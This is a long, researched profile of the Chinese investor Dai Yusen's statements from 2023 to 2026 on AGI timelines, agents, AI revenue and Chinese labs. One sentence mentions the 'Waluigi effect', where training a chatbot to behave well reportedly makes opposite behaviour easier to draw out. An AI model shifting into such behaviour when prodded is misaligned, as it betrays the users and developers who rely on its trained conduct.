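# Dai Yusen on when AGI will arrive: public statements from 2023 to 2026

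## Who Dai Yusen is, and the record from 2023 and 2024

Dai Yusen (戴雨森) is a Chinese venture investor and former entrepreneur. He is a managing partner at ZhenFund, a Beijing fund that invests in companies when they are just starting. He often talks on Chinese podcasts about what the newest AI models can do, which companies will make money from them and, occasionally, how far away artificial general intelligence (AGI) is. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Dai rarely defines the term, which makes some of his remarks about it hard to interpret.

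Dai left Stanford in 2009, at 22, to start a company in China with a partner. According to ZhenFund, every well-known venture capitalist they met turned them down except Bob Xu, later a co-founder of ZhenFund, who gave them $200,000. Their first project failed within six months. With RMB 300,000 left, they launched Jumei, an online retailer, which grew to RMB 10 billion in annual revenue and listed in New York in 2014 at a market value of $4 billion. It then lost 90% of that value. Dai joined ZhenFund in 2017.

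Three terms recur throughout these interviews. Scaling means improving models by using more computing power and data with broadly the same method. Developers train a reasoning model to work through a problem at length before answering. The usual examples are OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025. An agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans the steps, carries them out and corrects itself with little human attention. The public had not seen a reasoning model before the autumn of 2024, so anyone forecasting AGI before then was mostly forecasting how far scaling would go.

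### What ZhenFund owns

ZhenFund's best-known AI holding is Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. It also backed Manus and Genspark, which make agents, and HeyGen, which makes videos with synthetic presenters. ZhenFund credits Yuan Liu, another managing partner, with the first cheque to Manus, and lists HeyGen among the investments of Emma Yin, a partner. Dai's own list of AI investments includes Moonshot, Genspark, YouWare (a service for building software by describing it) and vLLM (software for running language models). He has also invested in a fragrance brand, a rocket company and the video game Party Animals.

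On that list, ZhenFund names Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, as a founder whom Dai backs, but it is unclear which investment this refers to. Wang started an AI company, Light Year, in 2023. According to TechNode's *Meituan co-founder's startup raises $230 million, achieves unicorn status in 100 days* (2023), however, the investors in its $230 million round were Source Code Capital, Tencent, 5Y Capital and Su Hua, the founder of the video app Kuaishou. ZhenFund may have invested in Light Year separately or backed Wang in something else.

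Moonshot was valued at $300 million after its first funding round, according to AI Technology Review's *The Rise of Moonshot from the Perspective of China's LLMs*. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot was close to finishing a round at just over $30 billion, about a hundred times the earlier valuation, and planned to list in Hong Kong. ZhenFund's return depends on the price it paid, the size of its stake and how far later rounds diluted it, but even a small early stake in such a company can be worth a great deal.

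Dai gains when other people believe in AI progress. An early-stage fund buys shares before a company has much to show, and later investors set the price, largely on expectations. When Dai tells a podcast audience that models are improving fast, the listeners include people who might fund, join or buy from companies that ZhenFund partly owns. They also include founders looking for their first investment, and a fund like ZhenFund depends on meeting those founders early.

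Dai also gains from getting the timing right, which gives him an incentive to be accurate. In *Fear of missing what?*, an article about Chinese investors after ChatGPT, Liu Dawei, founder of the venture fund Capital O, told Li that investing comes down to how much money a thing will make and when. An investor who expects AGI within two years should avoid start-ups whose product the next model will absorb, while one who expects it in fifteen can back them if customers pay in the meantime. Dai loses his investment if he gets this wrong, whereas a commentator loses only an argument. That is a reason to take him more seriously than most people who talk about AGI on podcasts. But the incentive applies to what he privately believes, and investors don't have to share valuable beliefs with competitors.

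Dai's portfolio companies benefit from different beliefs about AI, so discounting his bullish statements and trusting his cautious ones would not reliably correct for his conflict of interest. Moonshot, which trains its own models, benefits from the belief that better models change everything. Genspark and YouWare sell applications, and an application company is easier to fund if investors think the big developers will not soon make it redundant. A statement that AGI is further off than people think could therefore help one part of the portfolio while hurting another. Dai's admissions of specific errors are more reliable evidence, since it is hard to see which company profits from them.

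ZhenFund runs its own podcast, 此话当真. Crossing (十字路口), another regular venue for Chinese AI founders and investors, belongs to Koji Yang, whom ZhenFund lists as a venture partner. An interview between colleagues can be candid, perhaps more so than one with a stranger, but a host who is Dai's colleague has less reason to press him on a forecast that failed.

### 2023 and 2024

No statement from 2023 or 2024 has turned up in which Dai predicts the year AGI will arrive.

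The most obvious place to look for an AGI date is a conversation that Dai recorded on 31 May 2024 for AI科技评论 Talk, the podcast of the trade outlet AI Technology Review. No date from it has surfaced in writing, nor has one from the other likely venues: the journalist Zhang Xiaojun's podcast, the business publication LatePost (晚点), Crossing, and ZhenFund's own show. Dai may still have discussed the subject, since Chinese technology podcasts often run well over an hour and a remark in the middle of one can easily leave no searchable trace. If he did give a year in May 2024, it would be useful to have because he gave it a few months before o1 appeared, without knowing how much difference reasoning models would make.

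The surviving written record from early 2023 comes from ZhenFund as a firm. That March, the posts on its *ZhenNews* turned heavily to AI. They included a guide to using ChatGPT from other software, a comparison of GPT-4 with its predecessor and with Baidu's Ernie Bot, and, on 30 March, an item with the line "We have seen the flames of AGI!" *ZhenNews* attributed the line to "the researcher", not to anyone at ZhenFund. It almost certainly refers to the Microsoft study of GPT-4 that had "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in its title.

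ZhenFund's summary of that study, probably the same post, comes closest to defining AGI in the early material. According to ZhenFund, Microsoft's researchers meant systems that match or exceed human performance on a set of criteria that included grasping complex ideas and learning quickly from experience. They set aside the standard benchmarks because they could not inspect GPT-4's training data and had to assume that the model had already seen the test questions. They also judged that GPT-4 could be considered an early, incomplete version of AGI. If such a version counts, AGI had in some sense begun to arrive by March 2023, and asking for its date makes little sense. If a system must actually reach the human level across the board, the date was still highly uncertain. Someone could hold both views in the same month and sound very optimistic or quite sober, depending on which one a host asked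 about.

The firm's regular digests from those weeks have a similar tone, excited and mostly practical. In ZhenFund's *23 Latest AI Products at the end of March*, the investment team divided humanity into two camps, one calling for a halt to the training of large models and the other busy with research, applications and the question of how people and machines would live together, before moving on to the products. An earlier digest, ZhenFund's *When AI Can Write Games* (2023), opened with the "Waluigi effect", the idea that training a chatbot to behave well can make it easier to draw out the opposite behavior. So people at ZhenFund were reading about the stranger failures of language models as early as 10 March 2023. A year later the firm had turned its attention to agents. ZhenFund's *ZhenCraft Review* (2024) describes a gathering in Beijing on 9 March 2024 where more than fifty researchers,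 practitioners and investors discussed what agents could do and where start-ups might find an opening.

None of this can safely be attributed to Dai personally, although he is one of the firm's leading AI investors. The digests are credited to the investment team, and no remark from the agent event can be traced to him. He may have agreed with everything in these posts, or he may have thought the talk of AGI was overblown but seen no reason to stop a colleague from putting it in a headline.

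### The bet on Moonshot

Moonshot is stronger evidence, because ZhenFund invested money in it. The sources differ slightly on the date. ION Analytics' *Deal focus* puts an angel round with HongShan, Monolith Management and ZhenFund four months before a financing in October 2023, which makes it June. AI Technology Review dates Moonshot's first round to April. Either way, ZhenFund invested before Moonshot had released a product, while most of its peers were hesitating. Li found investors flying around the country to meet AI start-ups but closing hardly any deals, with eight closed so far that year.

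The investment is still only a bet, and a bet of this kind is very little evidence of when Dai expected AGI. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into a company that will either fail or multiply the stake by 100. The fund breaks even on average if the chance of success is 1%, or 2% if later rounds dilute its stake by half. Real funds want to do much better than break even, but the threshold stays low, and a fund can hold many such positions at once. The Wire China, using PitchBook data, counted 571 active investments at ZhenFund. Backing Moonshot in 2023 thus shows that Dai and his colleagues thought it had some reasonable chance of becoming very valuable, but not that they thought AGI was near.

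Moonshot did not need AGI to pay off either. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, pitched it largely on memory. In *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, a set of translated conversations, he argued that a model able to take in very long inputs without losing anything could learn a user's habits from their shared history, and that developers would eventually stop retraining models for particular purposes. The first version of the Kimi assistant, in October 2023, accepted 200,000 characters at a time. An investor could accept Yang's pitch, which was about what customers would want, without having any opinion about AGI.

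ZhenFund also already knew Yang. It had invested in his previous company, Recurrent AI, which AI Technology Review describes as a maker of AI tools for sales teams, and Moonshot was a spin-off from that company. Angel investors commonly back the same founder twice, so part of what looks in hindsight like foresight about AI may have been loyalty to a talented researcher.

### Sources, and the missing baseline

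The later record is fuller, but much of it exists in writing only as machine transcripts and summaries of Chinese audio, with obvious errors. A machine summary of *年终总结2* (2025), a year-end episode of the podcast What's Next (科技早知道), misspells the guest's name as "Dai Yusheng". Yopedia's *Dai Yusen's AI Investment and Ecosystem Analysis*, a summary of remarks from 2026, renders Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code as "Cloud Codes".

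Errors that read smoothly matter more than mangled names, which anyone can correct. Yopedia reports that Dai forecast a decline in OpenAI's revenue, then treats slower subscription growth as partly confirming the forecast. Falling revenue and slower growth are different predictions, and only the original recording could show which one Dai made. A summary can distort an AGI forecast in the same way, by shortening "perhaps by 2030, if scaling holds" to "by 2030", or by attributing to Dai a view that the host raised. A year that appears only in a machine summary is therefore weak evidence of what Dai predicted, even when it is stated clearly and without qualification.

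The sources don't show whether Dai's view of AGI has shifted "since 2023", because they contain no statement of his position from 2023 or 2024. Someone could have backed Moonshot while expecting AGI by 2027 or while finding the whole question idle, and the posts on ZhenFund's site fit both views equally well. Dai's later recollections of what people were forecasting in 2023 can't replace the missing statement, since people tend to remember their old expectations as closer to what happened than they were. He may well have changed his mind over those two years, perhaps more than once, but the sources only allow a comparison from 2025 onward.

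## 2025: confidence in agents, and lower expectations of AGI

Throughout 2025 Dai argued that agents were about to become a large business. By December he also thought that AI progress had slowed, that AGI would need new research, and that agents would take years to become reliable enough to work unsupervised. He still gave no date for AGI.

### The case for agents

No dated interview with Dai from the first months of 2025 is known, so the best evidence of his views then is his recollection on 31 December, in the year-end episode of What's Next. He said that around the start of the year many people wondered whether pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, had reached its limit, and whether the big companies would cut their spending. He said he had been firmly bullish because he saw opportunities in coding and agents. Manus then strengthened his view because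 it used an enormous number of tokens, the small chunks of text that developers use to measure and charge for a model's work.

Dai was interested in agents before the boom, though his recollection is flattering and his fund had backed Manus. Before 2025, ZhenFund held an event at which he discussed agents with Yichuan Hu, chief technology officer of the automation company Laiye, and Xu Tan of Microsoft Research Asia.

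In a chapter of Google Cloud's *一窥 AI 未来* (2025), a collection of short pieces by founders and investors, Dai explained how he thought agents worked. He divided an AI application into three layers. The bottom layer is the model, which most companies rent. The middle layer is context, which includes public information, an organisation's internal documents, and a user's habits and past conversations. The top layer, which he called the environment, consists of the tools through which a model acts on the outside world and gets feedback. Earlier models only produced text. A model that can run a program and read the error message can work out what went wrong and try again, and this ability is most of the difference between a chatbot and an agent. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 helped because an agent has to plan several steps ahead and notice when one of them has failed.

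Dai concluded that the software around the model was becoming more valuable. He called this software the "shell", and developers now usually call it the harness. He wrote that older AI products were like sashimi, where the quality of the fish decides everything, and newer ones were like Sichuan boiled fish, where the cook and the other ingredients matter too. The comparison is more favorable to Manus and Genspark, which build the software around models, than to Moonshot, which develops models.

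### Advice to founders in mid-2025

The Google Cloud report is dated only by year, but one contributor mentions Gemini CLI, a coding tool that Google released in late June, so it came out that summer at the earliest. Dai predicted that AI tools for work would enter a "tornado". He took the term from Geoffrey Moore's book *Inside the Tornado*, which describes how demand surges when a technology reaches the mainstream and dozens or hundreds of customers follow the first few large ones. Dai thought AI would spread faster than earlier software because people everywhere have much the same trouble writing code and making slides. He expected both record revenue growth and a huge bubble.

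His example was Cursor, an AI code editor whose annualised revenue had grown from $100 million to $500 million. The chapter gives this growth as 60%, but a fivefold rise is an increase of 400%. If 60% was a quarterly rate, the rise would have taken about ten months.

He also expected more "Lee Sedol moments", named after the Go champion who lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. He thought better training would take AI past the best people in more fields, and that in mathematics, programming and painting it was already close to professional level or beyond it. This is a strong claim but not a forecast of AGI, because a system can beat the best people in one field and be unable to do anything else, as AlphaGo was. If AI surpassed people in enough fields, it would be AGI in the usual sense, but Dai did not say whether he expected that or how long it might take.

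The report's most quoted advice on timing is to act now, design for the future and go global from the first day. It is probably Dai's, but the layout makes it hard to be sure because one page mixes texts by Dai, Guo Shanshan of Zhuofei Investment and Han Rui of Gaorong Ventures. The order of names and headings matches the advice to Dai. One of the other two texts is almost certainly Han's, because Han's own chapter repeats its image of a torch that lights only five metres ahead. The advice's emphasis on going global fits Dai's chapter much better than Guo's.

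Dai wrote (if it was Dai) that three years earlier nobody had predicted the breakthrough in large models, and that nobody could now predict where things would be three years later. Founders should therefore start building, gain experience and users, and assume that technology which was still clumsy and expensive would soon improve. This reasoning gives no basis for predicting AGI in 2028 or for ruling it out. The advice also suits Google, which sells computing to start-ups. Google's editors may have influenced the text, since Dai's chapter, like several others, praises Gemini by name.

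Other contributors expected agents to arrive more slowly. Jennifer Li, a partner at the venture firm a16z, thought they would take longer to become mainstream than most people expected. Yoav Shoham, a retired Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the model developer AI21 Labs, wrote that a tool that does excellent work 95% of the time and fails badly the other 5% is fatal for a business. Dai didn't discuss this problem in his chapter, but by December it was central to his view of agents.

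### "AGI by 2027" and the need for research

In mid-December Dai and his colleague Koji Yang recorded *与 Koji 的 2026 开年对谈* (2025), a conversation about the coming year, for ZhenFund's podcast 此话当真. Dai called 2026 the "Year of R", for return, research and remember. Return meant revenue and profit on what customers and investors had spent, research meant new methods, and remember meant AI that retains information about its users from one session to the next. Only a short machine-generated summary is available in writing. It includes advice to founders to bet on what the technology will support in six to twelve months, a much shorter horizon than any forecast of AGI.

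Dai was more explicit on What's Next two weeks later. He recalled that in 2023 many people had said AGI would arrive in 2027. Now, he said, people followed ChatGPT's daily users and advertising from month to month, which he called a shrinking of expectations. He didn't say whether he had ever believed the 2027 date himself, and the machine transcript becomes unintelligible just as he begins a sentence with "AGI is not".

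The change of mood is weak evidence about AGI itself. 2027 had not begun, so the forecast had not yet failed, and investors would watch the user figures of a company as large as OpenAI whatever they thought about AGI. But Dai also had technical reasons for lower expectations. He said that pre-training and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could still improve models a lot, but no longer in leaps like the one people had seen with GPT-3.5. AI that teaches itself, needs far fewer examples and keeps exploring and evolving would probably require new research.

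That description is the closest Dai came in 2025 to defining AGI. It is a demanding standard based on how a system learns, while AGI is usually defined by the work a system can do. In principle, a model could do most office work as well as people without learning anything from one day to the next.

In 张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录's *大模型季报跨年对谈* (2025), released a week earlier, the journalist Zhang Xiaojun also remarked that realism about AGI was returning. But her guest, the investor Li Guangmi, thought it very likely that existing methods could make models smarter than most white-collar workers. He also saw learning from users as a possible breakthrough, comparing it to nuclear fusion. Dai named a similar missing capability, but AGI as he described it required that capability, while much of what Li expected did not.

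Dai said researchers broadly agreed on the main candidates for a new approach, including continual learning (models that go on learning after release) and world models (models that learn how an environment behaves). He said the optimists among them thought a first signal might appear within two years, while others expected it to take longer. This is the closest the episode comes to an AGI timeline, but it is second-hand and covers only early signs of a new approach.

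He doubted that the large labs were the best place to look for one. They were competing directly on benchmarks, users and revenue, and a researcher with a very different idea could easily be sidelined. He saw this as an opportunity for new companies such as Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. As an early-stage investor, he had an interest in this conclusion, but the large labs did face the pressure he described.

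### Surprise at the Chinese labs

Slower progress at the frontier also helped to explain what Dai called his biggest surprise of 2025, that Chinese developers had kept up. At the end of 2024 he had doubted that they could, because they had fewer chips, less data and less money. He also feared that o1, which had just opened up another way to improve models with more computing power, would make the gap harder to close.

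Then DeepSeek released R1, and Moonshot followed with Kimi K2 in the middle of the year. Dai said Chinese companies had stayed close on performance while keeping training and running costs low. Among open models, which anyone can download and run, Meta's Llama was the standard choice at the start of the year, but Chinese models dominated by December. He said people had been wrong to treat DeepSeek as a one-off.

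He gave several reasons. The American labs had improved their models gradually, which left followers time to catch up. Methods spread quickly, partly because researchers at the leading Chinese and American labs had often been classmates. Chinese developers also used distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one, but Dai thought this explained only part of their progress. DeepSeek had developed multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs while running, and Moonshot had done original work on Muon, a method for adjusting a model's internal values during training.

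Dai was promoting a group of companies that included Moonshot, but he also admitted that he had underestimated them and named the development that had misled him. His optimism about Chinese labs also fits his caution about AGI. If the leading labs had made another leap like GPT-3.5, AGI might have seemed closer and Moonshot further behind.

### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

Dai's doubts about agents came largely from the slow progress of self-driving cars. Andrej Karpathy, who had led Tesla's work on self-driving, had talked of a "decade of agents". Dai found this convincing because Karpathy had seen how long the last part of the self-driving problem took. Ten years earlier, Dai said, a driverless car could already cover a dozen or so miles. The hard parts were handling unusual situations, recovering from errors and taking responsibility for accidents. By the end of 2025, Waymo's driverless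 taxis still operated in fewer than ten cities, and Tesla drivers using its self-driving software still had to watch the road.

Dai used the industry's levels to explain what an agent should be. At Level 2 a person must keep watching, and at Level 3 the system handles the task itself under set conditions. He put a real agent at Level 3 because its value lies in freeing someone's attention. In one highlighted quotation from the transcript he calls agents "level two", but this is almost certainly an error, because just before it he describes an agent as Level 3, and later he explains why that level is still out of reach. He probably said that an agent that needs watching is only an assistant.

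Dai argued that current models were not ready for Level 3 because they generate answers from probabilities and so can't avoid hallucinations. Their mistakes are also hard to predict. A developer fixes one failure, such as miscounting the letter R in "strawberry" (transcribed as "fried noodles"), and the next day the model can't tell whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. If about 5% of an agent's output may be wrong, Dai said, the user can either send it out and hope it is right or check all of it, and ten times as much output takes ten times as much checking.

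Suppose an agent writes 100 reports and 5 of them contain a serious error, but nobody knows which. Someone has to check all 100. If each check takes an hour, that is 100 hours of work, even if only one report is wrong. The big saving comes when people can safely stop checking. If a check costs $50 and 5% of reports are wrong, skipping it makes sense only when an undetected error costs less than $1,000 on average. At a 1% error rate, the limit rises to $5,000. An error in a report behind a large investment could easily cost more than that.

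This also fits the two markets that Dai saw for AI products. Professionals would pay for tools like Manus, which made them much more productive, but needed accurate results. Chinese companies were turning online novels into cheap AI-made comics and videos, and the technology was already good enough for these because viewers didn't much mind a few inconsistencies.

Dai said better models would not settle who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. An employee who hands in a report written by an agent is still answerable for it. Organisations might eventually accept that some mistakes belonged to the AI, he said, but they would have to change how they work and even their culture. The host, known as Xu Laoshi, thought people were too hard on AI, since human assistants also get bookings wrong and those mistakes are rarely fatal. Dai agreed that car accidents were more serious but thought agents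 needed nearly as much accuracy as driving does, because bad decisions can be expensive.

That seems too strong as a general rule. In the Google Cloud report, Jennifer Li noted that AI had advanced so far in programming partly because the results are easy to verify. If software can test an agent's work, nobody needs to spend those 100 hours reading it. Dai's comparison with cars is more persuasive for work like investment research, where checking a conclusion can mean redoing much of the analysis.

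Karpathy's phrase about a decade of agents refers to how long agents will take to become dependable. Dai also believes in a decade of agents, but he never used the phrase to date anything else, so it doesn't commit him to AGI in 2035.

### The bill comes due in 2026

Dai's worry about 2026 was mainly financial. He called it the first big year for AI companies to "hand in their homework", meaning to show users and revenue, and saw a real risk that they would disappoint. He still expected AI to bring very large returns eventually, and cited Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

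ChatGPT had about a billion monthly users, of whom about 5% paid, according to estimates in the conversation. Dai thought OpenAI had already won over most of the billion people easiest to attract, those who follow technology and want to get more done, and that price competition with Google would make it harder to turn the rest into subscribers. Li Guangmi was more hopeful and assumed that 10% of users would pay by 2030, giving OpenAI 400 million subscribers at $200 a year, or $80 billion in annual revenue.

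Dai argued that advertising would not necessarily fill the gap, because merchants spend a fairly stable share of their sales on it and ChatGPT would mostly take money from Google, Meta and TikTok. New money would come from AI doing work that people previously couldn't get done, so the errors agents make matter here too. He also thought OpenAI might become another Yahoo, which first represented a new technology and then lost out to other companies. According to Yopedia, he was still unsure in 2026 what return heavy spending on tokens would bring.

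Dai thought many investors misread history when they took comfort from AI chips being in full use, unlike the excess fibre-optic cable that telecom companies laid during the internet boom. Companies were still building at full speed when the crash began in March 2000, and the idle cable became obvious only later. Share prices follow expectations, he said, so an investor who waits to see idle chips before selling may already have lost half their money.

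The argument shows that busy chips neither rule out a crash nor signal one. Dai also didn't think bubbles were wholly bad. Drawing on a book about bubbles, he said the good kind leaves behind useful infrastructure and inventions, and involves professionals who can afford their losses.

He had partly acted on these views with his own money. Xu had heard him say on another podcast that he had sold all his shares. Dai replied that he had sold almost everything but still held Tesla, and that he had bought a little back the week before.

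## 2026: how the forecasts fared and what Dai revised

In a podcast interview from May or early June 2026, Dai revisited his forecast that OpenAI's revenue would disappoint. It had been partly right, but he had missed how much companies would pay for AI that writes code. Yopedia's summary, the only written version, doesn't name the host, who was probably Zhang Xiaojun. Dai had been on Zhang's show in 2025, and one of his examples in 2026 has his agent hiring Zhang's agent to help prepare for an interview. No later statement by Dai has turned up, on AGI or anything else, so his response to events from July to December is unknown, though those events can still test what he had already said.

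### What Dai missed about OpenAI

Yopedia's version of the forecast, that OpenAI's revenue would decline, is almost certainly a mistake. On What's Next in December 2025, Dai said that ChatGPT's numbers would certainly go up, but with more difficulty. By mid-2026 subscriptions were indeed growing more slowly, and advertising was developing more slowly than expected.

Corporate spending on coding more than made up for this. Dai attributed the surge to versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Anthropic's Claude, which could keep working through long programming tasks on which earlier models had failed. OpenAI also benefited through its coding agent, Codex. Dai said Codex offered similar capabilities to Claude Code at about half the price and was attracting more new users by May.

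OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion in November 2025, according to StrictlyVC, and passed $25 billion by about March, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap*. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026), in *31 June 2026*, thought it had recently passed $30 billion. On these figures, OpenAI's revenue grew by about half in roughly six months. Anthropic's grew far faster, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May. These are run-rates, which Anthropic calculates by multiplying its revenue over the previous 28 days by 13.

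The two companies count sales differently, which exaggerates Anthropic's lead. Evans notes that Anthropic reports revenue before subtracting the share taken by the partners that run its models, while OpenAI reports it afterwards. But partners would have to take more than a third of Anthropic's $47 billion to bring it down to OpenAI's level. Dai said that Anthropic had moved ahead in March, which looks slightly early.

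It is odd that Dai missed this, because he had been optimistic about coding and agents since the start of 2025 and his fund had invested in both. He seems to have judged OpenAI mainly as a consumer business. On What's Next he argued that companies selling tokens would not necessarily earn more as usage grew, just as Spotify users who listen to a hundred times more music don't pay a hundred times more. He doubted that someone paying $20 a month for AI would be paying $200 or $2,000 in ten years.

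That may prove right about ordinary users, but it was a poor guide to what companies would pay in 2026. A company that employs a programmer for $200,000 a year can afford a $2,000-a-month tool if it saves more than 12% of the programmer's time. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $60 billion by July, according to an item on the trading platform Webull, mostly because of Claude Code.

Dai gave two explanations for Anthropic's success that don't fit together very well. He said that Anthropic was run from the top, with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sending staff a memo every two weeks, whereas OpenAI spread its resources across many researchers' projects like an angel investor. But he also said that Anthropic had not set out to specialise in coding, and that its models became good at it as their training data included more code. If so, some of the success was luck. Most of what he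 knew about Anthropic was second-hand, since the company has little contact with China.

### Strong opinions, weakly held

Dai called his rule for changing his mind "strong opinion, weakly held", meaning that an investor should commit to a view and drop it when the reasons for it change. He compared the market's feedback to reinforcement learning and said early investors find happiness in getting "hit in the face" by it.

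He applied the rule to his own shares. In December he had sold almost everything, but after the coding surge he added shares in storage, processors and other hardware in short supply. He had already said on What's Next that he was a trader who modelled himself on the hedge fund manager Stanley Druckenmiller, rather than a value investor like Warren Buffett. A trader can reverse a position in an afternoon, while ZhenFund usually has to hold its stakes in start-ups for years. Dai's remarks about the coming year in the stock market may therefore go out of date within months.

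The rule is only useful to other people if the forecaster gives reasons they can check, as Dai did. He had said that the easiest users were already on ChatGPT and that merchants' advertising budgets were fairly fixed, and the 2026 figures contradict neither point. His forecast failed because it left out a third source of income. That kind of mistake is hard to avoid, since a forecaster can reason correctly about all of a company's existing businesses and still miss one that is about to grow quickly.

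### Software without profit

In December Dai had called 2026 the year when AI companies would have to show users and revenue. Anthropic did so easily, with second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and an adjusted operating profit of about $559 million, according to Webull, though Anthropic has tended to exclude stock-based pay from such profit figures. OpenAI's operating margin, already negative, fell further.

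By mid-2026 Dai was asking the harder question of whether the customers were making money too. Companies buy tokens to produce software that they hope will raise revenue or cut costs. Dai thought nobody had yet shown that it would. The equivalent of ten times as many engineers doesn't bring in more money if a company doesn't know what to build.

Suppose a company employs 100 engineers at $200,000 each and spends another $2 million on tokens, which doubles the amount of software they write. To get its money back, it must either earn $2 million more in profit from the extra software or manage with ten fewer engineers. If it keeps everyone and customers ignore the new features, its costs rise by 10% with no extra profit to cover them.

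Anthropic's revenue can't settle this question because it measures only what customers paid. Podcast Digest's *The ROI reckoning arrives* (2026), a summary of investment podcasts, describes several disappointed buyers from the same weeks. One very large American company had reportedly spent $200 million on tokens with "minimal results", and Uber had used up a year's Claude credits in four months without a measurable gain. Microsoft had reportedly dropped Claude because it cost too much. These anecdotes are second-hand, and an early gain can be real without being measurable.

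Dai said that many companies that had used huge numbers of tokens in March had already cut back, which Yopedia's summary presents as a sign that they had not got value for money. But Anthropic's run-rate rose by more than a quarter between May and July, so other customers more than made up for any cuts. Some of them may have been buying out of fear of falling behind, though this seems unlikely to explain most of a sixfold increase since December.

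Yopedia's figures for this part of the interview are unreliable. It gives a forecast that a company called "Antelope", presumably Anthropic, would reach $1 billion a month by the end of 2026, but Anthropic was already making more than three times that in May. The original figure may have been ten times higher, since Chinese has units for ten thousand and a hundred million, which automatic translation often converts incorrectly.

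Investors need to get back far more than Anthropic or OpenAI makes in sales. StrictlyVC reported in July that David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, put spending on AI infrastructure at $1.5 trillion for 2026 and calculated that the industry would have to earn $3 trillion to justify it. Anthropic and OpenAI then had combined revenue of about $90 billion a year. They would take 33 years to earn $3 trillion at that rate, or a little over five if their revenue doubled every year. Other companies also earn money from AI, so the industry would reach the total sooner. Dai said that payback might take years, and that investors would want answers sooner now that companies such as Amazon were raising money to build data centers.

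Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July after eight months, was more pessimistic. Fortune (2026) reported that Ho posted on X about being "paranoid" that cheap models would force the leading labs to spend ever faster without revenue ever catching up. Dai's fund could gain if that happened, because Moonshot makes cheaper models.

### Whether progress slowed

Dai's December view that AI progress was slowing has held up much less well. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts models into unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and goals by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%, the foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results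 that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Dai had said that models would keep setting benchmark records even as their progress slowed, so a high score alone doesn't prove him wrong. But a rise from under 1% to 70% in eight months is hard to describe as gradual improvement. The test also measures something close to what he thought was missing, the ability to explore and learn from very few examples. The score doesn't show whether OpenAI extended existing methods or found a new one, which Dai had predicted AGI would probably need.

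The gap between the two scores also supports his argument in the 2026 interview that the model is like a computer's processor and the harness around it is like the operating system. He said users could switch models within one harness, much as a computer maker chooses between Intel and AMD. Astra gained almost 30 points when the setup around it changed. But the better setup was made to suit OpenAI's models, which is not very encouraging for independent harness makers such as Manus and Genspark.

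A model that learns the rules of a game in one session may not retain them in the next. Dai had hoped that 2026 would bring AI with memory, and his example in the interview was an open-source agent that Yopedia calls "OpenCloud", probably OpenClaw. The agent keeps its memory in a text file, which it reorganises every day. This is useful, but the model itself learns nothing, so the agent does not achieve continual learning, which Dai had said was one of the breakthroughs researchers were looking for.

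Expectations of AGI recovered along with the scores. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the AGI era had begun. The return of such talk is no better evidence than its fading in 2025 was, and Brockman has an obvious interest in people believing it. Dai gave no date for AGI in his 2026 interview. The closest he came was to say that the three topics that had become most popular with venture investors were coding, world models and automated research, in which AI improves itself.

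### Agents still need checking

Dai was right that agents would remain too unreliable to work unsupervised. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

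The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. This matters for Dai's argument that checking is the bottleneck. If a model favors a model's answer over a better human one, people can't safely save time by having it check its own work or another model's.

Epoch's employees are skilled researchers, though, and plenty of paid work requires less skill. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center, which is work many employers would pay for. Dai's position in mid-2026 allowed for such gradual progress. He proposed judging agents by how long they could keep doing valuable work, but insisted that a person still had to be accountable for a decision such as an investment.

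Dai wrongly expected unreliable agents to sell poorly. In 2026 companies spent tens of billions of dollars on coding agents that still needed supervision. Programmers were already used to reviewing and testing code, so a Level 2 assistant was worth a lot to them.

### New mathematics

Yopedia's summary also claims that AI can't do truly new work, such as original jokes and new mathematical theories, which "remains a human strength". It contrasts this work with problems that resemble the human data a model has learned from, such as most coding and writing. The examples may be the summariser's, but Dai expressed the same idea when he advised individuals to concentrate on creating things that nobody has seen before, because that ability is hard to replace.

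On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras described it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). An invariant subspace is a part of a space that a transformation never moves anything out of. If you rotate ordinary space around an axis, for example, every point on the axis stays on it. A Hilbert space is a space with lengths and angles, and it can have infinitely many dimensions. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has an invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer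 proof checkers.

No model could have copied that operator from its training data, because nobody had found one. So if Dai meant that AI can't produce important new mathematics, he was proved wrong within about six months. He could reply that the proof still resembles the data because it combines known techniques, but most human proofs do that too. If he counted every success as familiar after the fact, no result could prove him wrong.

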